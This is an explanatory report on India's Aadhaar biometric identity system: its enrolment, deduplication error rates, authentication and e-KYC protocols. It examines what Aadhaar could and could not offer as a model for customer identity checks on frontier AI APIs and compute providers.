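# Aadhaar as a precedent for identity checks on access to frontier AI models and compute

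## What Aadhaar does and what an identity check on AI customers is for

Aadhaar is India's national biometric identity system. It gives each resident who enrols a random 12-digit number linked to ten fingerprints, scans of both irises, a face photograph, and the person's name, date of birth, gender and address. Adding a phone number and email address is optional. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a statutory body, runs the system and keeps the records in a central repository. An authorised bank or government office can send UIDAI a person's number with a fingerprint or face image, and UIDAI replies whether they match. Enrolment is voluntary and free, according to UIDAI's *About Your Aadhaar*, though governments can require the number from people who claim a subsidy.

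Companies that sell access to the most capable AI models, and companies that rent out the chips that run them, have started to ask who their customers are. Could they use a verification system like Aadhaar to find out, and could it protect privacy better than the checks they run now?

### Why India built it

Aadhaar began as a much narrower project. *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the CAG, the country's national auditor, traces it to March 2006, when the information technology department approved a scheme called "Unique ID for BPL (below the poverty line) families". The government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 as an office of the Planning Commission. On 29 September 2010, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh launched Aadhaar in Tembhli, a village in Maharashtra, and handed the first letter to a resident, Ranjna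 Sadashiv Sonwane. Her five-year-old son Hitesh got the second, and UIDAI's *National launch of the Aadhaar project* (2010) records that it would be his first proof of identity. UIDAI worked without a statute for seven years, until March 2016, and had issued more than a billion numbers by July 2016.

Aadhaar was meant to solve two problems, both described in the launch announcement preserved in Oneindia's *Manmohan Singh to launch Unique Identification Numbers today* (2010). Many poor people could not get benefits because they had no clear proof of who they were. The lists of people receiving benefits also contained duplicates and "ghosts", recipients who did not exist, and money was lost through both. Solving both problems meant enrolling every resident exactly once. *UIDAI's Public Policy Innovations* (Sharma, 2016), a favourable account of the project, describes UIDAI's task as ensuring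 that every resident has a number, has only one, and can use it to back up a claim about who they are.

The two problems probably weren't equally important in practice. An applicant with no papers could enrol through an "introducer", an authorised person who vouched for them. *UID's identity crisis* (Governance Now, 2015) reports that UIDAI, answering a freedom-of-information request in April 2015, said 219,000 people had done so, out of 835 million numbers issued, or about one in 3,800. The magazine concluded that the case for Aadhaar as a first identity document was dubious. The figure doesn't quite prove that, because people without papers may not have reached an enrolment centre yet, as the magazine allows, and someone with a locally issued card might still have had nothing that a bank in another state could verify. But it does suggest that for nearly everyone who had enrolled by 2015,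 what was new about Aadhaar was that a machine could check it and that it was hard to obtain twice. Most customers of AI companies probably already have documents too.

### How large it is

The central repository holds about 1.55 billion records, more than India's population. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026), written partly by UIDAI staff, says the repository keeps dead people's records because deaths are hard to verify. The government counts about 1.34 billion living holders. It also reports, in PIB's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026), that UIDAI has deactivated more than 25 million dead people's numbers (a crore is ten million). That is only about an eighth of the gap between 1.55 and 1.34 billion, so many dead people's numbers may still be active.

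Use of Aadhaar has grown faster than enrolment. In mid-2016 it handled about seven million identity checks a day, according to Sharma. It now handles around 100 million, and the UIDAI chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, says the authority is preparing for 250 to 300 million (IANS, *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications*, 2026). More than 3,100 benefit-transfer schemes and 360 public services rely on Aadhaar (Construction World, *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*).

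### What the number proves

The governing statute, *The Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services)* (Parliament of India, 2016), defines a resident as anyone who has spent at least 182 of the previous 365 days in India. Residents of any nationality may enrol, as UIDAI's *I am Resident Foreign National, can I enrol for Aadhaar?* confirms. Since 2019, Indian citizens who live abroad can also enrol once they arrive in India with a valid passport.

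An Aadhaar number therefore can't show that its holder is Indian, and section 9 of the Act states that neither the number nor a successful check of it proves citizenship or domicile. Practice seems to be looser than the law. The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States' response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition alleging that Aadhaar is treated as evidence of age, residence or citizenship by schools, in property transactions and on the voter registration form. These are one petitioner's allegations, but they are plausible, because once nearly everyone carries the same credential, officials will be tempted to accept it as proof of facts it never established.

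The Aadhaar Act lets governments require Aadhaar for welfare paid from public funds. For other services, an Aadhaar check can be compulsory only if a law passed by Parliament requires it. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and struck down much of its private use.

### Four operations

People tend to use "Aadhaar verification" as a single term for four things that happen at different times, only three of which UIDAI does.

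*Enrolling* creates a record. A farm labourer goes to an enrolment centre, shows her documents, and an operator captures her fingerprints, irises and face.

*Deduplicating* means searching the records of everyone already on file. If a man who enrolled in Patna applies again in Mumbai under a different spelling of his name, the system compares his biometrics with those of every earlier applicant, finds the Patna record and refuses him a second number.

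*Authenticating* compares one person with one record. A pensioner at a bank counter gives her number and puts a finger on a reader. UIDAI looks up the record under that number, compares the prints and answers yes or no. The difference in effort between this and deduplication is enormous. Sharma works through a case in which 750 million people have numbers and a million more apply each day: with ten fingers and two irises apiece, the search could need nine quadrillion comparisons daily. The pensioner usually needs one. (Two captures of the same finger never match exactly, so both operations make mistakes.)

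Aadhaar verifies who a person is, but other bodies decide what that person may have. At a ration shop, a matching fingerprint establishes that the woman at the counter holds a certain Aadhaar number, and the food department's list determines whether she gets subsidised grain. Rajeev Shukla, then a junior minister for planning, told the Parliament of India that Aadhaar is "merely an identity infrastructure" and that having a number does not entitle anyone to anything under any scheme.

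### What banks mean by knowing a customer

The usual model for checks on AI customers comes from banking rather than from national identity systems. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is before serving them and to watch for signs of misuse afterwards. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that US law requires a bank to identify each customer, assess their risk, and examine the risky ones more closely. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US rules at the time counted anyone with a stake of at least 25 per cent or with substantial control. The bank must also monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the government.

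When a company that says it imports furniture opens an account, the bank checks the director's passport but also wants to know whose money is behind the director. If large sums later pass through the account with no sign of a furniture trade, the bank has to notice. Aadhaar has no equivalent of this later monitoring, since a successful authentication only confirms the identity of the person at the counter.

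KYC is expensive, and its record is mixed. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, so it warrants some caution. They also recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston produced a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers who wanted to avoid notice split their deposits into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

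### Where a check on AI customers can happen

One place to check identity is the model API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a developer's model. The model runs on machines the developer controls, and a customer needs an account and a key to use it. The developer can ask for identification before issuing the key, limit what the key unlocks, and cancel it. It can also require the same check for its chatbot. None of this works for a model that anyone can download and run, because no request reaches the developer.

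Such a user still needs chips, and so does anyone who wants to train a new model, so rented compute is the other place to check. Egan and Heim want the US government to require checks on the largest customers of compute providers, and they base their argument on what renting lets a provider control and see. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can cut off access at any moment, whereas a chip sold abroad can't be recalled. Because providers bill by the hour, they already know how much computing each customer buys without looking at anyone's code or data. It is much harder for them to tell what the computing is for, since training a model and running one can both take a great deal of it.

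APIs and compute providers also have different customers. An API serves individuals, whom Aadhaar can identify, as well as firms. Anyone renting enough chips to train a leading model is almost certainly an organisation, and there may be several companies between its owners and the one named on the contract.

### Five questions, and how far Aadhaar goes with each

An access check rarely requires answers to all of the following questions. A developer selling a translation tool may need none, while a provider renting out thousands of chips may need the first four.

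| What the seller may need to know | Was Aadhaar built to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a real person or firm? | Yes for a person who has enrolled. No for a firm, because only individuals can enrol. |
| Do they hold other accounts? | Partly. It aims to stop one person from getting two numbers, but it does not count a person's accounts with a seller. |
| Who owns the firm? | No. It can confirm who a named owner is, but not that they own anything. |
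| Where are they based? | Hardly. It holds an address, which is not proof of domicile or of present location. |
| Are they qualified for a dangerous capability? | No. It holds no record of training, employer or licence. |

Aadhaar is probably most useful as a precedent for the question about other accounts. Any company can look at a passport, but it is much harder to know that the person holding it is the one whose account the company closed last month under another name. Deduplication exists to catch that kind of return. A seller would still have to link each account to something that stays constant for each person, and that link would also let the seller, or anyone who obtained its records, track the person. Aadhaar's promise of uniqueness also applies only within its own register, which leaves out most of the world's AI users.

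Aadhaar doesn't address the form this problem takes with firms. Egan and Heim expect customers who want to avoid scrutiny to split one large training project into pieces that each look unremarkable, as bank customers did with their transactions. If the pieces belong to different companies, a fingerprint search won't connect them. Aadhaar could help a little once someone has identified the owners. An Aadhaar record covers some of the details that Egan and Heim would have providers collect about each owner: name, date of birth, home address and a government-issued number. It doesn't prove nationality, which is a problem because ties to particular countries are a large part of what their scheme is meant to detect.

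Aadhaar doesn't establish where a person lives now. The 182-day residence rule covers only the year before enrolment, so someone who met it in 2017 may have lived in another country ever since.

In the case of dangerous capabilities, a virologist might want help with pathogen research that a developer refuses to the general public. The developer needs to know that she is a virologist, that her laboratory is real, and perhaps that it has approved the project. The Aadhaar Act deliberately limits what the register holds. It bars UIDAI from collecting caste, religion, income or medical history as part of a person's demographic details, along with any record of the benefits they receive. These limits protect the people on the register, but they also mean that a university or licensing body would have to vouch for the virologist's work, and the developer would have to decide whether that was enough.

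## Enrolment and deduplication: giving each person one number

### At the enrolment centre

The farm labourer in the earlier example applies at a centre that UIDAI doesn't run. Outside bodies called registrars capture the data, along with the enrolment agencies that work with them. CAG reports that since January 2019 UIDAI has paid a registrar 100 rupees for each application that ends in a new number. Koner and colleagues explain that UIDAI chose this arrangement to keep costs down, but acknowledge it puts data capture outside UIDAI's direct control. Several of the problems with the uniqueness of Aadhaar numbers began at these centres.

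The labourer shows the operator documents for her identity, address and date of birth. If she has none, an introducer or the head of her family can vouch for her, and the operator records that person's Aadhaar number. She also ticks a box to say that she is a resident, which requires 182 days in India. CAG found that UIDAI asked for no proof of this and had no way of checking it. UIDAI replied that self-declaration, together with the other documents, was the only practical method.

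The applicant then has her biometrics taken. She presses the four fingers of her left hand on a scanner, then the four of her right, then both thumbs. A near-infrared camera photographs her irises, and an ordinary camera photographs her face. The software scores the quality of each image as it comes in, so the operator knows when to retake one.

UIDAI tested this routine between March and June 2010 on about 75,000 people in mostly rural parts of three states, and enrolled 60,000 of them again three weeks later to see whether matching software would recognise them. According to UIDAI's January 2012 report, *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, enrolment took a little over three minutes on average. Scanning the irises took less than a minute of that, and many blind people gave usable images.

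The biometrics and personal details then go to UIDAI in one encrypted packet. The biometric data stay encrypted in transit and storage and, according to Koner and colleagues, never leave the central repository. Since July 2016 the packet has also included scans of the applicant's documents. Before that, agencies collected paper copies for a contractor to scan later, and some went missing. Nearly ten years after issuing the first number, UIDAI still couldn't tell CAG how many records had no supporting documents.

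### The search and the reviewers

UIDAI first compares the labourer's name and other details with those on file, which catches simple duplicates. It then searches its records for a match to her biometrics. It hired three competing vendors for this search, partly because nobody had run one at this scale and any one vendor's software might have failed.

According to Sharma, who used to head UIDAI, the authority paid its vendors per search and sent more applications to whichever was faster, more accurate and used less hardware. To check their work, it included test packets with known answers, without telling the vendors which they were. When one vendor reported a duplicate, UIDAI gave the same case to the other two without saying why.

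A person then reviews any match the software reports. If the reviewer agrees that the labourer is already on file, the labourer gets a rejection letter. Otherwise UIDAI generates a random number and posts it to her. UIDAI also has a "whitelisting" process for genuine applicants whom the search wrongly excluded.

Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reports an official's estimate that only about 10 per cent of people rejected as duplicates had consciously tried to cheat. The others had enrolled again because they thought it would get them a number sooner.

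CAG's figures for the numbers issued by 31 March 2019 show how many people took each route.

| Route | Numbers issued |
|---|---|
| Biometric search by software | 1,111,140,041 |
| Biometric search, then manual review | 8,945,010 |
| Children under five, no biometric search | 114,827,267 |
| People with no usable biometrics | 569,196 |

UIDAI issued about one number in eleven without the biometric search that is supposed to make each number unique. Nearly all of these went to children under five, because UIDAI takes only a photograph at that age and links the record to a parent's number. The child has to give fingerprints and iris scans at five and again at fifteen, and by November 2019 UIDAI had deactivated about 4.1 million numbers because the children had not done this. CAG pointed out that some of them might have enrolled again as new applicants. UIDAI said it had found very few duplicates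 among children, though it accepted that checking names and photographs is less robust than checking biometrics.

### Worn fingers and missing eyes

Many Indians do manual work, which wears down their fingerprints and makes them harder to match. Sharma recounts that an expert committee put the accuracy of deduplication by fingerprints alone at about 95 per cent. At that rate, if 0.05 per cent of 1.2 billion people tried to register twice, 30,000 duplicates would get through. Irises wear much less than fingertips, and iris scans fail for different reasons, so UIDAI added them at an estimated cost of 4.40 rupees a person, or about five billion rupees in all.

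UIDAI's policy is to enrol everyone, whatever the condition of their hands and eyes. Koner and colleagues explain that it therefore can't turn people away for falling below a minimum fingerprint quality. If the labourer's prints are faint, UIDAI keeps them and relies on her irises and, in more recent systems, her face. If she has lost a finger, the operator records the missing finger as an exception.

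A parliamentary committee quoted an expert who said that as many as 15 per cent of Indians might fail to enrol with fingerprints. UIDAI called this a misconception and said the true figure was 0.14 per cent, but its figure covers people from whom operators could get neither fingerprints nor irises. *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, adds that 2.9 per cent of people had poor fingerprints, 3.0 per cent had poor irises, and 0.23 per cent had both.

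If the two problems were unrelated, only about 0.09 per cent would have both. The actual share is higher, perhaps because hands and eyes both deteriorate with age. A second biometric therefore helps a great deal, but somewhat less than it would if the two failed independently.

For people with neither usable fingerprints nor usable irises, UIDAI compares names and other personal details, and staff manually check the application for fraud. *Performance Lessons from India's Universal Identification Program* (Gelb and Clark 2013) concludes that even a well-designed system has to offer an alternative to people whose biometrics fail.

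### Why false alarms grow with the register

A search of a large register can go wrong in a way that a one-to-one check can't, because every stranger on file is another chance of a mistaken match. Let p be the chance that the biometrics of two different people match. A new applicant then has a chance of 1 − p of not matching any one given record. If the register holds n people and the matches are independent of one another, the chance of matching none of them is (1 − p)^n. The false positive identification rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, is whatever remains:

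FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison, an applicant compared with n records has a chance of about n times p of being falsely matched, as long as that chance is small. A register ten times as large therefore gives about ten times as many false matches per applicant.

Critics warned early on that false matches could be a serious problem. UIDAI had analysed matches among only 40,000 sets of biometrics from its 2010 trial, in two groups of 20,000. Moneylife's *How UIDAI goofed up pilot test results* objected that this sample was far too small for a register of 1.2 billion people, and Moss (2011), in *India's ID card scheme*, concluded from UIDAI's own figures that the project would produce an unmanageable number of false positives. They were right to distrust the sample, because a group of 20,000 people contains about 200 million pairs, while 1.2 billion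 people form about 720 quadrillion. An error too rare to appear in the trial could still happen millions of times in the full register.

UIDAI's 2012 report largely answered the charge that the project couldn't work at all, because it measured errors on the live system with 84 million people on file. According to Nadhamuni's slides, the software wrongly flagged 2,309 of four million applications, a false positive rate of 0.057 per cent, and missed 11 of 32,000 duplicates, a false negative rate of 0.035 per cent. UIDAI found the false positives partly by looking for cases in which only one of the three vendors' systems reported a match. Eleven is a small number to base a rate on, but even twice that rate would be low.

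Dividing the false positive figure of 0.00057 by 84 million gives a p of about 6.8 × 10⁻¹², or one mistaken match in every 147 billion pairs. With this p and an n of 1.2 billion, the formula gives an FPIR of about 0.8 per cent, if UIDAI keeps the same matching method and threshold (the score above which two sets of biometrics count as a match). At UIDAI's peak rate of a million applications a day, false alarms to review would rise from about 570 a day to about 8,100.

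Hans Verghese Mathews of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, made this calculation the basis of a long dispute with UIDAI. In *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, Mathews (2016) estimated that in a population of 1.2 billion, one person in 121 would have biometrics that matched somebody else's, and called this far too high. His estimate agrees with the formula, which predicts about 4.9 million false alarms in total as the register grows from nothing to 1.2 billion people. Each false alarm involves two people, the applicant and the person already on file, so nearly ten million people would be involved, or roughly one in 121.

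In *biometric identification*, an earlier summary of his work, Mathews estimated how many of the reported matches would be real. Among the first 100 million people to enrol, he expected about 534,000 matches, 6 per cent of them mistaken. Among the last 100 million, he expected 1.28 million, 61 per cent of them mistaken. The number of people who try to enrol twice stays about the same in each 100 million, but false matches increase as the database grows, so eventually most of the people the software flags are innocent. An AI company that searched its customers' faces to enforce a one-account rule would have the same problem as it grew.

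UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that Mathews had made "serious mathematical errors" and that the problem was "non-existent". It argued mainly that nobody can extrapolate from a single measurement, least of all for a system that combines several biometrics, and that staff resolve false alarms, so nobody goes without a number because of one. Mathews quotes and answers these arguments in *A request for specifics*.

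The mathematical objection is weak. Mathews pointed out that the formula holds for any combination of biometrics, and the measurement at 84 million already came from the combined system. His colleague Prakash (2016) noticed that UIDAI itself had written in its 2012 report that the false positive rate "grows linearly with the database size". The formula's assumption that false matches are independent is questionable, since they may cluster on people with poor prints. If they do, the rate would grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because someone who matches five strangers still counts as only one false alarm.

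UIDAI could also have lowered p by requiring a closer match, so that fewer strangers matched. Adding another biometric, such as the face, might have let it do this without missing more duplicates. Mathews's estimate therefore describes the 2012 system at a larger scale, which isn't necessarily the system UIDAI went on to run. Prakash complained, fairly, that UIDAI could have settled the matter by publishing a newer error rate but hadn't.

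UIDAI's best point is about human review, which Mathews said his paper didn't deal with. A false alarm that a reviewer clears only delays the applicant. CAG's later figures allow a rough check on both sides. For the 1.12 billion people who had gone through the biometric search, the formula predicts about 4.3 million false alarms. UIDAI had by then issued 8.9 million numbers after manual review. Some of those reviews probably had causes other than chance matches, so the two figures needn't agree. But they suggest that Mathews was about right on the scale of the problem, or even low, and that UIDAI was right that reviewers could clear millions of people. It is harder to say how often reviewers make mistakes. UIDAI's report describes the number of people wrongly refused after review only as "negligible".

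### Bharat ABIS

UIDAI has since built its own search software, Bharat ABIS (automated biometric identification system), with researchers at IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute. Koner and colleagues describe it in a May 2026 paper, in far more detail than UIDAI had published about the commercial systems.

The software first finds the fingertips, irises and face in the images, scores their quality and looks for signs of fakery. Neural networks then turn each image into a list of numbers, so that two images of the same finger give similar lists. Each finger gets 192 numbers, and the face and each iris get 512 apiece. The full template has 3,456 numbers and takes up 13.5 kilobytes.

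To compare two people, the software calculates a similarity score for each finger, each iris and the face by multiplying the corresponding entries in their lists and adding up the results. It then combines the scores using relative weights of 12.5 for the face, 6.25 for the irises, 2.3 for thumbs and index fingers, and 1 for the other fingers. If the total passes the threshold, the case goes to a human reviewer. One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can hold 40 million templates and run 100 complete searches a second, so about 39 such servers could hold the whole register of 1.55 billion.

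The main test searched only for adults, in a nationally representative sample of 20 million records. Of 34,812 people who weren't in the sample, the software wrongly flagged 35, an FPIR of 0.10 per cent. Of 37,835 known duplicates, it missed 18, a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.05 per cent. UIDAI's targets were 0.5 per cent for FPIR and 0.1 per cent for FNIR. Koner and colleagues report that three commercial systems that UIDAI uses did about as well or slightly worse on the same sample.

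They also tested each biometric separately, which shows how much combining them helps. With the FPIR held at 0.1 per cent on 20 million records, searching by face alone missed 63.6 per cent of duplicates, a single finger 60.3 per cent and a single iris 85.5 per cent. Ten fingers missed 1.3 per cent, and ten fingers with both irises 0.14 per cent. The face result is a warning for any company that would have only a selfie to search with, although a better face model might do much better than this one.

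The paper's results for larger registers are less reassuring. These are the miss rates when Koner and colleagues adjusted the threshold each time to keep the FPIR at 0.1 per cent.

| Records searched | Duplicates missed (FNIR) at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15% |
| 20 million | 0.28% |
| 50 million | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 1.2% |
| 150 million | 2.2% |
| 200 million | 3% |
| 220 million | 4% |

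The miss rate of 0.28 per cent for 20 million records in this series doesn't agree with the main test, where 18 misses work out at 0.05 per cent at the same false alarm rate. The comparison of separate biometrics gives a third figure, 0.01 per cent, for all three combined on 20 million records. The paper doesn't explain the differences. They matter because Bharat ABIS would fail to meet UIDAI's target at this setting with a rate of 0.28 per cent, but would beat it comfortably with 0.05 per cent.

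In the paper's results at 220 million records, the software missed 4 per cent of duplicates with an FPIR of 0.1 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent with an FPIR of 0.5 per cent. By accepting five times as many false alarms, UIDAI could cut missed duplicates by more than 90 per cent. UIDAI was right in principle when it told Mathews that the error rate needn't follow his curve, but a stricter threshold on its own reduces false alarms only by letting more duplicates through.

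Koner and colleagues report no accuracy for the full 1.55 billion. They expect false alarms to rise with the size of the database and misses to stay about constant if the threshold doesn't change, and they write that scaling up "will require significant innovations". If UIDAI kept the threshold that produced an FPIR of 0.5 per cent at 220 million, the formula gives an FPIR of roughly 3.5 per cent at 1.55 billion. UIDAI issued 32.5 million numbers in 2020–21, or about 89,000 a day, so reviewers would have to clear about 3,000 false alarms a day. That seems manageable for a government, but the load would have been much less manageable in 2012, when a million people were applying daily.

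UIDAI hasn't waited for the full-scale results. Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home grown biometric deduplication platform* reports that by February 2026 several states were using a search platform UIDAI had developed with IIIT Hyderabad, and the article's description of it matches Bharat ABIS.

### Duplicates from outside the matcher

In 2012 UIDAI reported that about 0.5 per cent of applications were repeats and that its software caught 99.965 per cent of them. It predicted that "only a few thousand" duplicate numbers would exist once 1.2 billion people had enrolled. By November 2019, according to CAG, UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicates. To let all of these through, the software would have had to miss about 8 per cent of the repeat applications UIDAI expected, more than 200 times the miss rate UIDAI had measured.

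UIDAI told CAG that the search was 99.9 per cent accurate and did somewhat worse on people with poor biometrics. Poor prints could explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. There were also several ways to get a second number before the software had a fair chance of finding the first.

One was the exception for people without usable biometrics. Biometric Update's *Phase II of Aadhaar aims to ramp up enrollment* (2013) reports that in late 2012 UIDAI cancelled 384,000 of the 410,000 numbers it had issued under this exception, or 94 per cent. If CAG's total of cancelled duplicates includes these, they make up most of it. The overlap is unclear because UIDAI didn't give CAG the dates when it issued or cancelled the duplicates. Either way, the exception was meant for people who had lost their hands or eyes but was evidently open to many others.

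Operators also caused errors. Nadhamuni's slides mention some who used their own biometrics "to help residents". If the labourer's fingers were too worn to give an acceptable scan, an operator could scan his own instead, which put his fingerprints in her record. If he did the same for the next person, the search would match the two residents, and the system might refuse a number to someone who had never had one. The slides appear to attribute 40 per cent of suspected duplicates to this and to other packets containing the wrong person's biometrics.

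People can also mix biometrics on purpose. An applicant who already has a number might give some of her own fingerprints and some of a friend's. Nobody on file has that combination, so the search may find no match. Nadhamuni says systems that compare one biometric at a time have particular difficulty with such packets. Koner and colleagues list other tricks that UIDAI has to look for, including toe prints, the middle joints of fingers, artificial eyeballs, and fake fingerprints made from silicone, latex or wood glue. Their fake-fingerprint detector catches 99.5 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of live fingers.

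This limits the accuracy figures' value as evidence about fraud. The 37,835 duplicates in the main test were people whose fingers, irises and face all matched an earlier record, and staff had already confirmed each duplicate. The sample excludes applicants who had a friend's hand scanned in place of their own and those whose duplicates nobody found. The published miss rate therefore applies to honest or careless repeat enrolments. The rate for determined cheats is probably higher, and none of the published tests measures it.

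CAG also found the opposite fault, in which UIDAI had issued numbers to different people with the same biometric data. At the regional office in Bengaluru, residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers from 2015–16 to 2019–20. UIDAI said it ran an automated search for duplicates already on file, but CAG doubted that this worked well, because residents of one region were still reporting 860 cases in a single year. CAG acknowledged that the number was tiny relative to the register. It couldn't check other regions because UIDAI didn't give it access to their documents and said that headquarters kept no regional figures.

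Poor capture also meant costs for people who were enrolled only once. In 2018–19 UIDAI processed 30.4 million biometric updates, and 73 per cent were voluntary updates that the holder had to pay for. CAG took this as a sign that the original scans had often been too poor to use for later identity checks, and argued that UIDAI shouldn't charge people for a fault that wasn't theirs. UIDAI answered that it couldn't tell whether a failed match came from a bad original scan or from something else, such as a badly placed finger.

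## Authentication and e-KYC: what is asked, answered and recorded

When a pensioner scans her fingerprint at a bank counter, the print passes through the bank's computers, and usually another company's, before it reaches UIDAI. UIDAI designed the authentication protocol so that neither company can read the print on the way and the bank can later prove that UIDAI's reply is genuine. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019) describes the protocol in detail, though some of its rules have since changed.

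### One authentication, step by step

The bank is a requesting entity, meaning UIDAI has licensed it to send requests. Smaller organisations can send requests through a licensed entity if it registers them with UIDAI. IANS reports that more than 600 entities now use Aadhaar.

The pensioner starts by giving her Aadhaar number, or a temporary number that stands in for it, and UIDAI uses this to find her record. The bank must also get her explicit consent. UIDAI rejects any request whose consent field doesn't contain the letter Y, but the bank's software fills in that field, so UIDAI can't tell whether anyone asked her. Her fingerprint is better evidence that she took part. However, the protocol also allows requests that check only details such as a name or date of birth, which a bank could send from its files without her involvement.

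An Aadhaar holder can prove her identity with a fingerprint, an iris scan, a photograph of her face or a one-time code. To use a code, she needs the phone registered on her record. The code works only for the transaction that requested it, so another app that intercepts it can't use it for something else. Biometrics have to come from a registered device, which has its own certificate and signs each capture. This makes it harder to submit a saved image from an ordinary computer.

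In 2019, UIDAI required a second factor with any face check. It has since dropped that rule in practice. Koner and colleagues write that most of the 100 million daily checks now rely on a single biometric, usually one fingerprint or the face. For people with worn hands, UIDAI has a service that tests and ranks all ten fingers so that they know which one to use.

The device then encrypts the captured data with a new key for each transaction, and encrypts that key with UIDAI's public key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only UIDAI has the private key needed to decrypt the result. The device also adds a hash, a short code calculated from the data that would come out differently if the data were altered. UIDAI forbids the bank and its suppliers from storing the captured data on devices or in log files.

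The bank's server adds its licence key, signs the request and passes it to an authentication service agency, a company with a private line to UIDAI's data centres. Some requesting entities have their own line and send requests to UIDAI directly. UIDAI accepts requests only from internet addresses it has registered.

UIDAI checks the signature and the licence, decrypts the data and recalculates the hash. It refuses an exact copy of an earlier request, so an eavesdropper can't record one and send it again. It also refuses requests more than 24 hours old. UIDAI chose such a long window because many readers are in places with poor signal, where a shop may need to save requests and send them later.

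Finally, UIDAI compares the pensioner's fingerprint with her record and sends back a signed yes or no. The bank is supposed to keep the whole signed reply, which would let it show an auditor that UIDAI had matched her by fingerprint, and when.

### More than yes or no

The reply contains slightly more than a yes or no, though UIDAI describes it as a "yes/no" with no personal information in it. If the answer is no, the reply includes an error code, so the bank learns whether the fingerprint didn't match, the pensioner had locked her biometrics, or UIDAI had cancelled her number. The reply also records separately whether the name, gender, date of birth, phone number, email address and parts of the address matched. A bank that submits a name and a date of birth can therefore find out which one didn't match.

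A requesting entity can ask whether someone is at least a certain age. A shop selling alcohol could ask whether a customer is 18 or over without seeing their date of birth. An AI company that had to keep children off a service would want much the same check.

This works well if the company asks once. A company that held someone's number could ask again with other ages, and since each answer halves the remaining range, seven questions would find any age from 0 to 127. UIDAI can refuse a company permission to use personal details in its requests, and it logs every request, so it could catch a company doing this on a large scale. But the yes-or-no format doesn't prevent repeated questions by itself, so the protection depends on UIDAI's supervision.

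### What e-KYC sends

A bank opening an account needs the customer's name and address, which authentication alone can't supply. With e-KYC, the customer authenticates and UIDAI then sends the bank his details. He has to use a biometric or a one-time code, so the bank can't get the details using only what it has on file. UIDAI's *Aadhaar e-KYC API Specification* (2019) lists everything in the reply.

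| Item | What UIDAI sends |
|---|---|
| Aadhaar number | All 12 digits to some bodies, only the last four to the rest |
| Personal details | Name, gender, and date or year of birth |
| Address | Up to 11 parts, from house and street to post office and country, plus a "care of" name |
| Photograph | The face photograph on record |
| Token | A code for this person that is specific to the requesting entity |
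| On request | Name and address in an Indian language; a signed, printable Aadhaar letter |

The format has no field for fingerprints, irises, phone number or email address, but it does include a photograph of the face. This seems to conflict with Koner and colleagues' statement that biometric data never leave the central repository. When UIDAI designed e-KYC, the photograph was mainly for a clerk to look at. UIDAI now uses faces for matching, and a company that has collected a million e-KYC photographs could do the same.

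UIDAI encrypts the reply so that only the requesting entity can open it, though UIDAI can approve an arrangement in which the intermediary decrypts the data instead. The reply includes an expiry time, after which the entity may no longer use the data and should request a fresh copy. Compliance depends on the entity, because the encryption doesn't prevent it from keeping data it has already opened.

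The 2019 specification describes a planned change that would have given customers more control over e-KYC by one-time code. UIDAI would send an eight-digit number to the customer's phone and use it as part of the key that encrypts the reply, so the company couldn't read the reply until the customer supplied the number. The specification also lists an error code for customers who have opted out of e-KYC, with a note that opting out wasn't yet possible.

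UIDAI promoted e-KYC as a replacement for photocopies, and it does improve on them. A customer who hands over a photocopy of his Aadhaar letter reveals his full number on paper that anyone can copy or alter. UIDAI signs the e-KYC record, so the bank can detect any change, and a clerk with a handheld device can open an account in a village. But e-KYC gives a company far more information than it needs if it only has to know whether the customer is a real person.

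### Checking without asking UIDAI

Offline verification lets a company check a customer's details without contacting UIDAI. The customer presents a file or QR code that contains some of their details and UIDAI's digital signature. The company checks the signature to confirm that the details are what UIDAI issued.

A valid signature doesn't show that the person presenting the file is the person it describes, because files are easy to copy. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, companies used to have two ways to check. They could compare the customer's face with the often unclear photograph in the QR code, or send a code to the phone number the customer gave and check that number against the one in the signed file.

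On 9 December 2025, UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025) introduced the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential, a signed document that can hold the last four digits of the number along with the person's name, address, gender, date of birth and photograph. The holder may share all or only part of the credential. The regulations also introduced offline face verification, which compares the customer's live face with the photograph stored in their Aadhaar app.

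UIDAI launched a new Aadhaar app on 28 January 2026. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *New Aadhaar App dedicated to the nation* (2026), a hotel can generate a QR code to request the details it needs, and the guest shares only those. The ministry also expects cinemas to use the app to check customers' ages, and companies to use it to verify gig workers.

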